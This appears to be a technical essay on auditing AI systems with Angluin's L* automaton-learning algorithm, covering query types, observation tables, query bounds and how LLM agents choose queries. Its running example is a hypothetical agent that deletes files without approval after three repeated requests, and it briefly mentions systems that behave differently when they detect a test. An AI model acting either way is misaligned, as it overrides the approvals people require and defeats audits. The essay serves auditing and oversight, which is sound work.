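# Auditing AI systems with membership queries: Angluin's minimally adequate teacher as a template

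## What is a minimally adequate teacher, and who plays it in an audit?

An outside auditor sends an AI system inputs, records what it does, and makes a claim about how it behaves in general. The possible inputs are practically unlimited, because any conversation can continue for another message, but the auditor can try only some of them, because each query takes time and money. An outside auditor also often has access only through the interface that customers use. *Audit Me If You Can* (2026), on testing large language models for unfairness, treats strict query budgets and closed-box access as the normal conditions of independent auditing. Its method keeps an upper and a lower bound on a fairness score and narrows the gap between them as answers accumulate. A score is not enough for an auditor who wants to describe a whole behaviour, such as when an agent deletes files.

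Computational learning theory, which studies what a learner can infer from which evidence, has a precise version of this problem. *Learning regular sets from queries and counterexamples* (Angluin, 1987) describes a learner who can ask two kinds of question about an unknown behaviour. Angluin calls a party that answers both kinds correctly a minimally adequate teacher. With such a teacher, the learner can recover any behaviour of a certain simple type exactly, using few questions. The model is a good template for an audit because it lists the requirements for exact knowledge, so an auditor who lacks one of them can work out what they can no longer learn, or how much harder it is to learn.

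### The two kinds of question

*Queries and Concept Learning* (Angluin, 1988) explains the questions with an example from poker. A learner does not know the rules and wants to find out when one hand beats another. The learner asks about pairs of hands, and the unknown target is the set of all pairs in which the first hand beats the second.

A membership query concerns one case. For example, the learner might ask whether a particular hand with a pair of twos beats a particular hand with a pair of jacks, and the teacher would answer no.

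In an equivalence query, the learner proposes a whole hypothesis. It might propose that the first hand wins whenever it contains two or three cards of equal value. That is wrong, so the teacher answers no and gives a counterexample, a case on which the hypothesis and the truth disagree. One counterexample is the twos against the jacks, which the hypothesis counts as a win and the rules do not. Another is a queen-high hand against a jack-high hand with no pair on either side, which wins although the hypothesis excludes it. The teacher may return either. Angluin required a learning method to succeed whichever counterexample it receives, so *Formalized Run-Time Analysis of Active Learning* (2026) refers to many minimally adequate teachers for the same hidden target. *Learning from Equivalence Queries, Revisited* (2026) relaxes Angluin's requirements by considering less hostile choices of counterexample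 and letting the learner stop before the hypothesis is exactly right.

The learner also needs a hypothesis class, the set of behaviours assumed to include the true one. Angluin assumed that the learner's description language contains at least one correct description of the target. If the language had words for the values of cards but none for suits, for example, the learner could not describe a flush correctly, however many questions it asked.

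Membership queries alone can never identify a system's behaviour when the cases can be sequences of any length. Infinitely many behaviours agree on every sequence up to the length of the longest one the learner has asked about, but differ on longer ones. Equivalence queries alone are enough in principle, since the learner can submit one hypothesis after another until the answer is yes, but this may take a very long time.

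### Behaviours over sequences

Angluin's 1987 result concerns languages, which are sets of sequences of symbols drawn from a finite alphabet. For an auditor, the language is the set of input sequences on which the system shows the behaviour in question. A finite automaton is a machine with finitely many states. It reads a sequence one symbol at a time, moves from state to state as it reads, and accepts or rejects the sequence according to the state in which it ends. The languages that finite automata can recognise are called regular languages, the "regular sets" of Angluin's title.

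Consider an agent, a language model that acts through software tools, with access to a folder of files. It should delete a file only after approval, and each approval covers one deletion. In fact it gives in at the third unapproved request in a row. Write *a* for a message that grants approval and *r* for a request to delete, and count a sequence as accepted if the agent deletes a file in response to its last message. If every deletion sets the count of refusals back to zero, four states describe the agent completely:

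| State | After *a*, go to | After *r*, go to | Accepts? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Start | 3 | 2 | no |
| 2. One request refused | 3 | 3 | no |
| 3. Next request will succeed | 3 | 4 | no |
| 4. File just deleted | 3 | 2 | yes |

The flaw is visible in the third state, which the agent reaches after either an approval or two refused requests. After two refusals, it behaves exactly as if someone had approved.

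An auditor cannot see this table, only the answers. Of the seven sequences with at most two messages, counting the empty one, only *ar* leads to a deletion, as the intended rule requires. All eight sequences of three messages also fit the intended rule, except *rrr*. If the auditor submitted the intended rule as an equivalence query, a minimally adequate teacher would answer no and return *rrr*, or perhaps a longer sequence such as *arrrr*.

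### Where the model came from

Maler and Mens (2016), in *Learning Automata over Large Alphabets*, trace the problem back to Edward F. Moore's *Gedanken-experiments on sequential machines* (1956). Moore asked how an experimenter could identify an unknown machine from its responses, gave an exponential procedure for doing so, and proved that the problem is inherently exponential. E. Mark Gold returned to the problem in *System identification via state characterization* (1972). According to Rivest and Schapire's *Diversity-Based Inference of Finite Automata* (1994), Gold assumed that the experimenter can reset the machine to its initial state, and showed that an experimenter who also knows the number of states in advance can identify the machine in finite time.

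Angluin contributed an efficient algorithm, L*, which needs a number of queries that is polynomial in the number of states and the length of the longest counterexample. Its efficiency depends heavily on the freedom to choose questions. In 1978 Angluin and Gold had both proved that finding an automaton of at most a given size that fits a fixed set of recorded inputs and outputs is NP-complete, meaning that nobody knows a fast general method for it. Rivest and Schapire concluded that active experimentation is indispensable for inferring automata. An auditor who receives only a provider's logs can't experiment and faces the harder problem of learning from a fixed record.

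The 1988 paper placed the two questions among six kinds of query and applied them to classes other than automata, such as logical formulas. The 1987 pairing has lasted best, and *Learnlib 10 Years Later* (2025), on a software library for learning automata, still describes it as the field's usual framework.

### The system as half a teacher

Angluin had in mind expert systems that would learn by asking human instructors questions. An audit reverses these roles, so the AI system, itself a product of machine learning, is the teacher and the auditor is the learner. The auditor tries to learn the system's behaviour, which Angluin's framework takes as fixed, regardless of how the system acquired it.

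The word "teacher" here doesn't imply knowledge or good will. The agent answers the membership query *rrr* by receiving three requests and then either deleting a file or leaving it alone. Asking the agent whether it would ever delete a file without approval only shows what it writes in reply, which may have little to do with what it does on the third request.

No such arrangement exists for equivalence queries. To answer one, somebody must compare the hypothesis with the system's behaviour on every possible input, and running the system tests only one input at a time. The developer can do little better, because having a model's internal parameters does not provide a correct description of what it will do. Angluin remarked in 1988 that it may be unreasonable to expect correct answers to equivalence queries from a human expert. *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks*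 (2023) extends the doubt to automated systems, while accepting that human experts can often answer membership queries. The auditor therefore has to replace equivalence queries with further tests, which may find a counterexample but cannot confirm that the hypothesis is correct.

### Three translations

In Angluin's model, the learner sends strings of symbols and gets back yes or no, but real systems take messages and produce text or actions. So an auditor must first decide which kinds of message count as symbols, how a string of symbols becomes a real conversation, and who or what turns the response into a yes or no. *AutoODD* (2025), in which a language-model agent searches another system for failures, has a component for each: templated prompts, a converter that turns a prompt into an input such as an image or a simulator setting, and an output that is true if the system failed and false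 if it passed.

The auditor has to choose the symbols, because the theory takes them as given. *Exactly Learning Regular Languages Using Membership and Equivalence Queries*, a set of lecture notes on L*, states that the learner knows the alphabet. In the approval example, the symbol *a* covers both "go ahead" and a formal sign-off with a ticket number. If the agent accepts one and ignores the other, the alphabet is too coarse, and the same query will get different answers depending on the wording. Finer alphabets require more queries. Maler and Mens give an example in which the inputs are numbers from 1 to 99 and the target distinguishes only a few ranges. With every whole number as its own symbol, L* needed 789 membership queries. A method that groups numbers into ranges needed only 7, though it used 5 equivalence queries where L* used 2.

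Turning symbols into a real conversation can be hard. In 1988 Angluin gave the example of a program that learns to recognise tumours, which may be able to specify the features for a query but not produce an X-ray that shows them. Sometimes the obstacle is physical. *Model Learning* (D'Souza, 2020) describes researchers who built a Lego robot to press the keys of a smartcard reader for internet banking so that they could learn its behaviour. They recovered a four-state machine, which exposed a security flaw. For the file-deleting agent, the auditor has to supply a folder of plausible files, somebody with the authority to approve, and a wording for each request. Any of these may influence the result.

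The auditor also needs a rule for the verdict. It has to settle, for example, whether moving a file to the recycle bin counts as deletion, and whether announcing a deletion without carrying it out does. The auditor can inspect the folder, or ask a person or a second model to judge the transcript, but these methods will sometimes disagree. The rule also has to cover unclear cases. In *L*LM* (2024), a language model labels sequences according to a description of a task, and the experiments with L* count "unsure" as no. In an audit for a dangerous behaviour, the same convention would bias the result towards finding none.

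All three decisions should be fixed before the first query, since changing one halfway through changes the language under study. They also limit the finding, because an automaton over *a* and *r* describes the agent only as tested with one set of wordings and assessed by one judge.

### Five assumptions

Angluin's guarantee depends on five assumptions, each of which is open to doubt for AI systems. Most are so natural for abstract machines that theorists hardly mention them.

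1. The answers come from one fixed function of the query. The same sequence always gets the same answer, whoever asks and whenever. Chat models commonly pick their words partly at random, and providers replace models, so neither half of this is safe. It would fail too if the system behaved differently whenever it detected a test.

2. The auditor reads each answer correctly. A judge who mistakes a refusal for a deletion puts a false fact into the record, and L* has no means of doubting it.

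3. Every query starts from a fresh state. Rivest and Schapire point out that Angluin's procedure depends critically on a reset. For a plain chatbot a new conversation may be enough. An agent with a memory, or with a folder that earlier queries have altered, needs its whole environment restored. If the approval agent's count of refusals carried over between conversations, a single *r* would get a no on Monday and a yes on Wednesday. Rivest and Schapire's own methods work in one continuous experiment without a reset, but they prove success only for special kinds of automaton.

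4. The behaviour has a small description in a class the auditor knows. Finiteness alone is worth very little here. *Computability of Agentic Systems* (2026) proves that a language model with a finite context, the stretch of text it can take into account at once, is equivalent to a finite automaton, but the states of that automaton are entire contexts. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) and a context of 100,000 tokens, their number is a one followed by half a million zeros. A huge number of states need not be fatal if the behaviour is regular in some other way: Rivest and Schapire inferred an automaton based on Rubik's Cube, with about 10^19 states, in some two minutes on a computer of the time, by describing it through the outcomes of tests. There is also some evidence that agents look simple from far enough away. *Automata from Agent Traces* (2026) extracts compact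 automata from records of language-model agents at work, and *ATLAS* (2026) does something similar for an agent that probes computers for security holes, after first abstracting its raw records. Both learn from runs that had already taken place, so a small model may reflect how little those runs covered as much as how simple the agent is.

5. Someone answers equivalence queries. This one fails in practically every audit, including audits of systems that satisfy the other four perfectly. An auditor of the approval agent who never happens to send three requests in a row will arrive at the intended rule, and every answer received will support it.

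## How does Angluin's algorithm recover a behaviour from chosen questions?

L* sorts histories into groups. A history is the sequence of messages a system has received so far, and two histories belong in the same group if they leave the system in the same state. An auditor can't see the state, but can send the same further messages after each history and compare the responses.

In the approval example, the agent has deleted nothing in a fresh conversation or after a single request, *r*. One further request produces no deletion in either case, but two further requests distinguish the two histories. The agent refuses both in the fresh conversation, but after *r* they complete a run of three and the agent deletes a file. The first refused request must therefore have changed something in the agent. No continuation distinguishes *a* from *rr*.

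Formally, two histories *u* and *v* are equivalent if, for every continuation *s*, the system shows the behaviour on *us* exactly when it shows it on *vs*. Björklund, Björklund and Martens, in *Learning Algorithms*, treat the Myhill–Nerode theorem about this relation as central to many methods for learning regular languages. The theorem states that a language is regular exactly when the relation sorts all histories into finitely many classes, and each class then corresponds to one state of the smallest automaton for the language. An auditor can therefore describe a system's states without inspecting its internals. The approval agent's four states are the four kinds of history that its behaviour distinguishes, and they need not match anything a developer would find among the model's parameters.

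If the answers are correct, one separating continuation proves that two histories lead to different states. Failing to find one doesn't prove that they lead to the same state, because there are infinitely many continuations left to try. So at any stage the auditor may have missed some states, but won't have listed the same state twice. *Automata Learning with an Incomplete but Inductive Teacher* (Stan, Pommellet and Jacquot, 2026) states this asymmetry formally.

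### The observation table

The auditor keeps the answers in a table. Each row is labelled with a history and each column with a continuation. Each entry answers the membership query formed by the history followed by the continuation, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. *L\* Search and Inference of Deterministic Finite Automata* compares a row to a fingerprint of its history. If the table had every possible sequence as a row and as a column, two histories would have identical rows exactly when they were equivalent, as *Optimizing Automata Learning via Monads* (2017) points out. The auditor works with a finite part of that infinite table.

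The upper part of the table holds histories that the auditor uses as candidate states. The lower part holds every upper history extended by one symbol, unless the extended history is already in the upper part. The lower rows show where each transition leads.

L* then runs as follows.

1. Start with the empty history as the only upper row and the empty continuation as the only column. Fill the table with membership queries.

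2. Check that the table is closed, meaning that every lower row is identical to some upper row. If one is not, the system can reach a state for which the upper part has no candidate. Move that history to the upper part, add its one-symbol extensions below, and fill the gaps.

3. Check that the table is consistent, meaning that whenever two upper rows are identical, they remain identical after the same symbol extends both histories. Suppose they don't, and that after the symbol *b* the rows differ in the column *e*. Then the continuation *be* separates the two original histories. Add it as a new column and fill the gaps.

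4. Once the table passes both checks, build the hypothesis. It has one state for each distinct upper row and starts in the row of the empty history. A state accepts if its entry under the empty continuation is 1. From the state of history *u*, the symbol *b* leads to the state whose row matches the row of *ub*.

5. Submit the hypothesis as an equivalence query. If the answer is yes, stop. If the teacher returns a counterexample, add it and all its prefixes (the shorter sequences with which it begins) to the upper part, and go back to step 2.

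Step 4 only works if the table passes both checks. Björklund and colleagues explain that a table that is not closed has transitions to unknown states. In a table that is not consistent, the same symbol would lead from one state to two different states.

### The approval example in full

The auditor first asks about the empty sequence (written ε), *a* and *r*, and the answer is no each time. All three rows are identical, so the table is closed and consistent, and the first hypothesis has a single state. Under this hypothesis, the agent never deletes anything.

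The teacher returns the counterexample *ar*. The auditor adds *a* and *ar* to the upper part, which takes four new queries: *ar*, *aa*, *ara* and *arr*. Only *ar* gets a yes. The rows for ε and *a* are both 0, but appending a request to each gives *r*, which is a no, and *ar*, which is a yes. The table is therefore inconsistent, so the auditor adds *r* as the second column. Filling that column takes another four queries, *rr*, *aar*, *arar* and *arrr*, and brings the total to 11.

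| Part | History | ε | *r* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upper | ε | 0 | 0 |
| Upper | *a* | 0 | 1 |
| Upper | *ar* | 1 | 0 |
| Lower | *r* | 0 | 0 |
| Lower | *aa* | 0 | 1 |
| Lower | *ara* | 0 | 1 |
| Lower | *arr* | 0 | 0 |

Every lower row now matches an upper one, and no two upper rows are the same. The second hypothesis has three states, which we can call "no approval", "approval waiting" and "file just deleted". An approval in any state leads to "approval waiting". A request in "approval waiting" leads to "file just deleted", and a request in either of the other states leads to "no approval", exactly as the intended policy requires.

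The auditor's model is wrong, even though it fits every answer received and matches the specification. The row for *r* is identical to the row for ε, so in the model a refused request leaves the agent unchanged. In *arrr*, one of the eleven queries, the first request uses up the approval and the agent refuses the next two. One more request would have produced an unapproved deletion and exposed the error.

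L* settled on the safe policy here because it proposes the smallest automaton that fits the answers, and the specification needs three states where the agent's real behaviour needs four. A hidden condition that switches on a behaviour often takes extra states to describe, and L* leaves those states out until an answer requires them. A match between the learned model and the specification is therefore weak evidence that the agent follows the specification when the specification is also the simplest account of the answers. An auditor could easily mistake the match for confirmation, because L* arrived at the specification without having access to it.

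Few sequences would expose the mistake. Of the 63 sequences with at most five messages, only *rrr* and *arrrr* do. The teacher returns *rrr*.

After receiving *rrr*, the auditor adds it and its prefixes, *r* and *rr*, to the upper part of the table. This takes nine new queries, bringing the total to 20. The rows for ε and *r* are still identical, but adding a request to each history gives *r* and *rr*, whose rows now differ (0 0 and 0 1). The difference is in column *r*, so the auditor adds the column *rr*. Seven more queries complete the table. Its 39 entries need only 27 distinct queries because many entries represent the same sequence. The last column below gives the corresponding state in the agent's true automaton, numbered as before from 1 (the start) to 4 (a file just deleted).

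| Part | History | ε | *r* | *rr* | State |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upper | ε | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Upper | *a* | 0 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Upper | *ar* | 1 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Upper | *r* | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Upper | *rr* | 0 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Upper | *rrr* | 1 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Lower | *aa* | 0 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Lower | *ara* | 0 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Lower | *arr* | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Lower | *ra* | 0 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Lower | *rra* | 0 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
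| Lower | *rrra* | 0 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Lower | *rrrr* | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

The table is closed. Two pairs of upper rows are identical, *a* with *rr* and *ar* with *rrr*, and both pairs stay identical after either symbol, so the table is also consistent. The third hypothesis has four states. From state 1, for example, an approval leads to the row for *a*, which is state 3, and a request leads to the row for *r*, which is state 2. Reading off the other transitions in the same way reproduces the agent's true automaton, so the teacher answers yes.

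The identical rows for *a* and *rr* show the flaw. The auditor did not need to suspect a rule about three requests, because L* derived the decisive test, the column *rr*, from the counterexample. L* could not have derived that test until somebody produced the counterexample.

### Why the hypothesis grows, and where it stops

The proof that L* always ends with the right answer relies partly on the fact that histories with different rows in the table lead to different states of the true automaton, since their entries differ in at least one column. So if the smallest correct automaton has *n* states, the table can never contain more than *n* distinct rows.

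Second, a hypothesis built from a closed and consistent table reproduces every entry in it. Easwaran (2005) proves this by induction in *Inferring Automata and its Application to Compositional Verification*. The upper part of the table contains every prefix of each of its histories, so the hypothesis can read a history one symbol at a time and reach the state with that history's row. Every suffix of a continuation in the columns is also a column, so after the hypothesis reads the continuation's first symbol, it is in a state whose entry for the remaining symbols is already in the table.

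Finally, every other automaton that fits the table either describes the same language as the hypothesis or has more states. An automaton that fits needs a separate state for each distinct row. If it has no extra states, each transition can lead to only one state, because only one has the required row. Björklund and colleagues cite this result as the first theorem of Angluin's paper.

Suppose the teacher returns a counterexample. The true automaton fits the table, because all the answers came from it, but it disagrees with the hypothesis, so it must have more states. The next hypothesis fits a table that includes all the old entries and the counterexample. It therefore also fits the old table and disagrees with the old hypothesis, so it must be larger than the old one. Each counterexample adds at least one state, and since the number of states can't exceed *n*, L* makes at most *n* − 1 wrong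 hypotheses. A hypothesis with *n* states has to be correct, because the true automaton also fits the table and is no larger. It is also the smallest correct automaton, since *n* is the fewest states a correct automaton can have.

In the approval example the hypotheses had one, three and four states, so the first counterexample added two states and the second added one.

An audit that ends early can keep part of this guarantee, because every difference between rows comes with a continuation that anyone can send to the system to check it. After eleven queries, the auditor of the approval agent could correctly report that an approval changes what the agent does next, and give *r* as the test. The claim that a refused request changes nothing rested only on the two continuations tried so far, and it was false. A report of an unfinished audit should therefore list the differences found separately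 from the similarities assumed. Even the differences depend on correct answers, since one false entry can separate two equivalent histories and add a state to the model that the system does not have.

### Getting more out of each counterexample

The original L* is wasteful. The final table above has thirteen rows for four states, and most of the excess comes from adding every prefix of *rrr*. D'Souza reproduces a review that describes the same problem in practice, where counterexamples from testing or monitoring may be extremely long and are rarely as short as possible.

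In 1993 Rivest and Schapire showed that a single well-chosen ending of the counterexample is enough. Suppose the auditor holds the second hypothesis, the intended policy, and finds in a log the conversation *ararrrr*, whose last request led to a deletion. The auditor replaces the beginning of the conversation with the upper history that, according to the hypothesis, leaves the agent in the same state, and sends the rest unchanged. If the hypothesis were right, the replacement would make no difference.

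Replacing the first three messages, *ara*, with *a* gives *arrrr*, and the agent still deletes a file. Replacing the first five, *ararr*, with the empty history gives *rr*, and the agent deletes no file. Replacing the first four, *arar*, with *ar* gives *arrrr* again. So the error in the hypothesis is at the fifth message, where *arr* is treated as equivalent to a fresh conversation. The continuation *rr* distinguishes the two, so the auditor adds it as a column. The search needed only one new query, *arrrr*, because the answer for *rr* was already in the table. The original L* would have added five more histories to the upper part, along with their extensions.

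Each replacement halves the stretch in which the error can lie, so a counterexample of a thousand messages takes about ten queries to analyse. Isberner and Steffen (2014), in *An Abstract Framework for Counterexample Analysis in Active Automata Learning*, reduce the task to searching a sequence of zeros and ones, which starts with 0 and ends with 1, for two neighbouring entries that differ. They remark that the method can be quite tricky to implement correctly, and that some people have even disputed its correctness.

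With Rivest and Schapire's method, a new hypothesis can contradict answers the learner has already recorded. The method may add a long column without adding the shorter endings of that column, and the original proof that the hypothesis reproduces every entry relied on those endings. Easwaran gives a proof that the hypothesis still reproduces every entry, but Isberner, Howar and Steffen (2014), in *The TTT Algorithm*, describe a case in which it does not. Their target accepts sequences with 3, 7, 11 and so on occurrences of one symbol. The learner has already seen the target accept a sequence, yet its next hypothesis rejects everything. The recorded answer is a counterexample that the auditor can use without an equivalence query. An auditor using this method should therefore check each new hypothesis against the whole record before looking for counterexamples elsewhere.

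Kearns and Vazirani saved further queries by replacing the table with a discrimination tree. Each branching point holds a continuation and each leaf holds a state. To classify a history, the auditor sends it followed by the continuation at the top, takes one branch for yes and the other for no, and repeats this at each branching point until reaching a leaf. For the approval agent, the auditor tries ε first, and a yes means state 4. After a no, the auditor tries *r*, and a yes means state 3. After another no, *rr* separates state 2 from state 1. The history *aa* needs two queries in this tree, whereas the table required three.

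Given the same counterexamples, *ar* and *rrr*, the original L* recovers the approval agent with 27 distinct queries, Rivest and Schapire's method with 19, and a tree-based learner with 15. All three make the same eleven queries before the second equivalence query, and all then propose the intended policy. Rivest and Schapire's method and the tree-based learner save queries only in processing *rrr*, after someone has found it.

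TTT, the tree-based algorithm of Isberner and colleagues, deals with counterexamples that contain a lot of irrelevant material. In their example, a program can open, read and close a file, but can write to it only if an earlier command has set the file to read/write mode. The command has no visible effect until somebody opens the file and writes to it. A monitor might catch this in a run of fifteen operations, of which only the mode change, an opening and the write matter. Rivest and Schapire's method would keep everything after the mode change as a column and repeat it in later queries. TTT uses this long continuation only temporarily, then builds shorter ones by putting a single symbol in front of a continuation it already has. It ends up with the same tree it would have built from a counterexample containing only the three relevant operations.

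On a model of a telephone system with 664 states and counterexamples of 2,000 symbols, Kearns and Vazirani's algorithm sent about 670 times as many symbols as TTT, and Rivest and Schapire's sent up to 1,100 times as many. Methods that store nearly all prefixes or suffixes, such as the original L*, ran out of memory on long counterexamples. On a 50-state model with few loops, however, Kearns and Vazirani's algorithm sent fewer symbols than TTT once counterexamples reached about 800 symbols. In an audit of an AI agent, each symbol is a message that the agent must process, perhaps with tool calls and a folder to restore afterwards, so the length of the queries can matter as much as their number.

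In a tree, the next query depends on the previous answer, whereas an auditor can send the queries for all of a table's missing entries at once, to many copies of the system. An auditor short of time rather than money might therefore prefer the table. Frohme, Howar and Steffen (2025), in *LearnLib*, choose TTT for learning from a system in continuous use, where a monitor may need days to find a counterexample and the resulting record is extremely long. Their software library also includes newer learners, such as ADT and L#, which choose each input based on the system's response to the previous one and so can distinguish more states with fewer queries.

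## How many questions does it take?

Learning the approval agent took between 15 and 27 membership queries, depending on the algorithm, but the agent has only four states and the auditor distinguished only two types of message. For a larger system, the number of queries depends on the number of states *n* in the smallest correct automaton, the number of symbols |Σ| (in an audit, the number of message types) and the length *m* of the longest counterexample. *Can LLM Agents Infer World Models?* (Menaged, Lior and colleagues, 2026) gives bounds for two algorithms. L* needs on the order of |Σ|*n*²*m* membership queries, and TTT needs on the order of |Σ|*n*² + *n* log *m*.

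For a system with ten states, 20 message types and counterexamples of up to 50 messages, L* needs about 100,000 queries and TTT about 2,060, ignoring constant factors. Nearly all of the difference comes from the way L* stores counterexamples. L* receives at most nine counterexamples, since each adds at least one state, but each can add 50 histories to the upper part of the table. L* also adds histories to close the table, so there can be 460 upper rows. With 20 one-symbol extensions for each upper row and ten columns, the table can have 96,600 entries. TTT keeps one history for each state. It places 200 transitions with at most nine queries each, and analyses each counterexample with about six queries.

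*Formalized Run-Time Analysis of Active Learning* proves a bound with no hidden constants for L#, one of the newer learners, and a computer has checked the proof. Counting both kinds of query, L# needs at most (|Σ| + 1)*n*(*n* + 1) + (*n* + 1)⌈log₂ *m*⌉ + 1, where the brackets mean rounding up. For the ten-state system, that is 2,377 queries. The bound applies to Mealy machines, which produce an output after every symbol instead of accepting or rejecting the whole sequence.

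A Mealy machine is often the more natural model for an audit, because the auditor sees how the agent responds to every message. A single conversation of three requests therefore answers the queries *r*, *rr* and *rrr*. The 27 queries that L* needed for the approval agent fit into seven conversations, the longest of which has six messages.

The number of possible prompts does not appear in any of these formulas. With 20 message types, there are about 10^65 conversations of 50 messages, yet 2,377 queries are enough. Doubling the number of message types roughly doubles the bound, and doubling the number of states nearly quadruples it. Doubling the length of the longest counterexample adds only 11 queries. An auditor should therefore expect the number of queries to depend mainly on how many situations the system distinguishes and how many message types the audit includes.

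That helps only if the number of states is small, and it can grow quickly. An agent that keeps track of ten independent yes-or-no facts can have 1,024 states, which raises the bound to about 22 million queries. In *Error-awareness Accelerates Active Automata Learning*, Kruger, Junges and Rot (2026) call scaling to larger models the field's primary challenge, particularly when there are many possible inputs, and say that modern algorithms fail to scale even if most inputs in every state only lead to errors. An agent that refuses nearly everything can therefore still take many queries to audit, since a standard learner tries every message type in every state.

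### Why the auditor needs both kinds of query

With membership queries alone, an auditor can never rule out that the system differs from the auditor's model on some longer sequence. Knowing the system's number of states, *n*, makes the task finite, but *Canonical Algebraic Generators in Automata Learning* (2023) notes that the number of queries can still be exponential in *n*. The hard cases are systems that react only to a password, because the auditor may have to try exponentially many sequences to find it.

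Being told whether each hypothesis is right would not help an auditor much without counterexamples. *Formalized Run-Time Analysis of Active Learning* includes a proof that, without them, no algorithm can learn every automaton with polynomially many queries. Most of the value of an equivalence query is in the counterexample, so an incident report that contains the whole conversation is far more useful to an auditor than a report that the hypothesis was wrong somewhere.

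Angluin (1990) settled an open question in *Negative Results for Equivalence Queries* by proving that equivalence queries alone are not enough for efficient learning. Few counterexamples would be needed if the auditor could submit any set of predictions as a hypothesis. There are about 10^203 automata with ten states and 20 symbols. If the hypothesis predicts, for every input, whatever most of the remaining candidates predict, each counterexample rules out at least half of them, so 674 counterexamples would be enough. Angluin described this majority-vote strategy in 1988. But the auditor has to submit an automaton, and the majority's predictions may not fit into any automaton of manageable size.

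The 1990 proof uses families of small automata for which this problem is unavoidable. For any moderately sized hypothesis the learner submits, nearly every automaton in the family classifies some input differently from the hypothesis. Angluin calls that input, together with the hypothesis's classification of it, an approximate fingerprint. A hostile teacher returns the input as the counterexample, which eliminates only the few automata that classify it as the hypothesis does. The teacher can repeat this for more than any polynomial number of rounds. The proof doesn't depend on unproven assumptions about computational difficulty, but it applies to exact learning and doesn't rule out learning an approximately correct answer efficiently.

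Membership queries solve the problem of redundant examples because the learner chooses the input. An auditor who works only from incident reports can't choose, because the cases depend on what users happen to do, and a hundred reports may all rule out the same few hypotheses. Testing variations on one incident can be more informative than waiting for the next report.

### How far a better algorithm could reduce the cost

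In *Lower Bounds for Active Automata Learning*, Kruger, Garhewal and Vaandrager prove a lower bound on the number of queries that any learning algorithm needs in the worst case. They construct a family of machines in which the learner must find out separately where many transitions lead. With ten states and 20 symbols, there are 95 such transitions, each with five possible destinations. In the worst case, the learner needs either four membership queries to rule out four of the destinations or one counterexample to settle each transition. The total is at least 380 if each failed equivalence query counts as four membership queries. An earlier bound from 1997 gave about 119.

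The best algorithms are already fairly close to this limit. The guarantee of 2,377 is about six times the minimum of 380, and both grow in proportion to |Σ|*n*². An auditor who needs to ask far fewer questions has to merge message types, for example, or assume more about the system, rather than rely on a better learner.

Kruger and colleagues consider the assumption that short continuations are enough to distinguish any two states. They report that one or two symbols often suffice in practical applications. Their adaptation of L# tries every continuation up to a chosen length and needs no equivalence queries if the assumption holds. It would have caught the approval agent, because the continuation *rr* distinguishes a fresh conversation from one with a refused request. But if the agent gave in at the fifth request instead of the third, distinguishing those two histories would take four further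 requests. A search limited to two would miss the difference and return the intended policy. Extending the search to four messages means trying 30 continuations with two message types, but 168,420 with 20 types.

All these figures leave out the search for counterexamples. Kruger and colleagues note that for larger systems, the tests that replace equivalence queries usually outnumber the queries used for learning.

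### How the cost depends on the hypothesis class

An auditor who can assume a different kind of behaviour may need far fewer questions. Suppose an agent's decision to delete a file depends only on features of a single message, such as whether it comes from an administrator, cites a ticket or is marked urgent. The agent deletes the file if the message satisfies at least one of several conditions. Each condition requires certain features to be present, and no condition requires a feature to be absent. Logicians call such a rule a monotone DNF formula.

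Angluin gave an efficient method for this class in 1988. The auditor starts with the hypothesis that the agent never deletes anything, so a counterexample is a message that leads to a deletion. The auditor removes the message's features one at a time, leaving a feature out if the agent still deletes the file and putting it back if not. The features that remain, perhaps "administrator" and "ticket", form one complete condition. The auditor adds it to the hypothesis and asks for the next counterexample. With 30 features and four conditions, the method takes at most five equivalence queries and 120 membership queries, although there are about a billion combinations of features.

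Counterexamples are as important here as they are for automata. With 30 features and 16 conditions, the method needs at most 17 equivalence queries and 480 membership queries. Angluin showed that some rules of that size would take at least 32,767 queries if the teacher replied only "no" to a wrong hypothesis, without a counterexample.

Removing features works because, under a monotone rule, an extra feature can never prevent a deletion. A rule such as "delete if an administrator asks and logging is off" is not monotone unless the auditor listed "logging off" as a feature. The problem becomes much harder when conditions can require features to be absent. From 1992 until 2025, the best algorithms for a rule with *k* conditions took time that grew as 2^*k*. *Faster exact learning of k-term DNFs with membership and equivalence queries* (Alman, Nadimpalli and colleagues, 2025) reduced this to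 roughly 2^√*k*.

An auditor who wrongly assumes that the rule is monotone may discover the mistake. The method's hypothesis contains only conditions it has tested, so if the rule is monotone, the agent will delete every file that the hypothesis predicts it will. If the agent leaves one of those files alone, the rule is not monotone.

Asking for a less complete description doesn't always reduce the number of queries. *An L# Based Algorithm for Active Learning of Minimal Separating Automata* (2026) considers the problem of learning the smallest automaton that accepts every sequence in one set and rejects every sequence in another, where either answer is acceptable for the remaining sequences. The bound on the algorithm's number of queries is exponential in the number of states, though this doesn't rule out an algorithm that needs fewer.

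### Do AI agents ask good questions?

Sometimes the auditor is itself a language-model agent that decides what to try next, as in *AutoODD*. Menaged and colleagues tested how well such agents choose their questions. They randomly generated 80 hidden automata, each with two symbols and between two and nine states, and gave each agent one tool for membership queries and one for equivalence queries. For each automaton, an agent could make at most twice as many queries as the more efficient of L* and TTT needed. The models were Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Gemini 3 Flash, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-5.4 (with thinking mode off).

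L* and TTT identified every automaton. No model succeeded more than 25% of the time on automata with eight or nine states. Reasoning before each query made a large difference on smaller automata. On those with four or five states, Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded in 85% of cases and Gemini 3 Flash, which reasoned only at some steps, in 15%. The three models that didn't reason never identified an automaton with four or more states.

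When Gemini 3.1 Pro did identify an automaton with eight or nine states, it used about 46% more queries than TTT. There were only 20 automata of that size, so this figure is based on at most five successful runs, probably on the easier automata. It also understates how many more tests the model would need in a real audit, because it counts an equivalence query the same as a membership query, and an auditor would have to replace each equivalence query with a batch of tests. The classical algorithms never make more equivalence queries than the automaton has states, but Gemini 3.1 Pro did so in 92.5% of cases. To recover the rule "contains at least one *b*", it made only three queries, all of them equivalence queries, while L* made six queries in total and TTT made nine.

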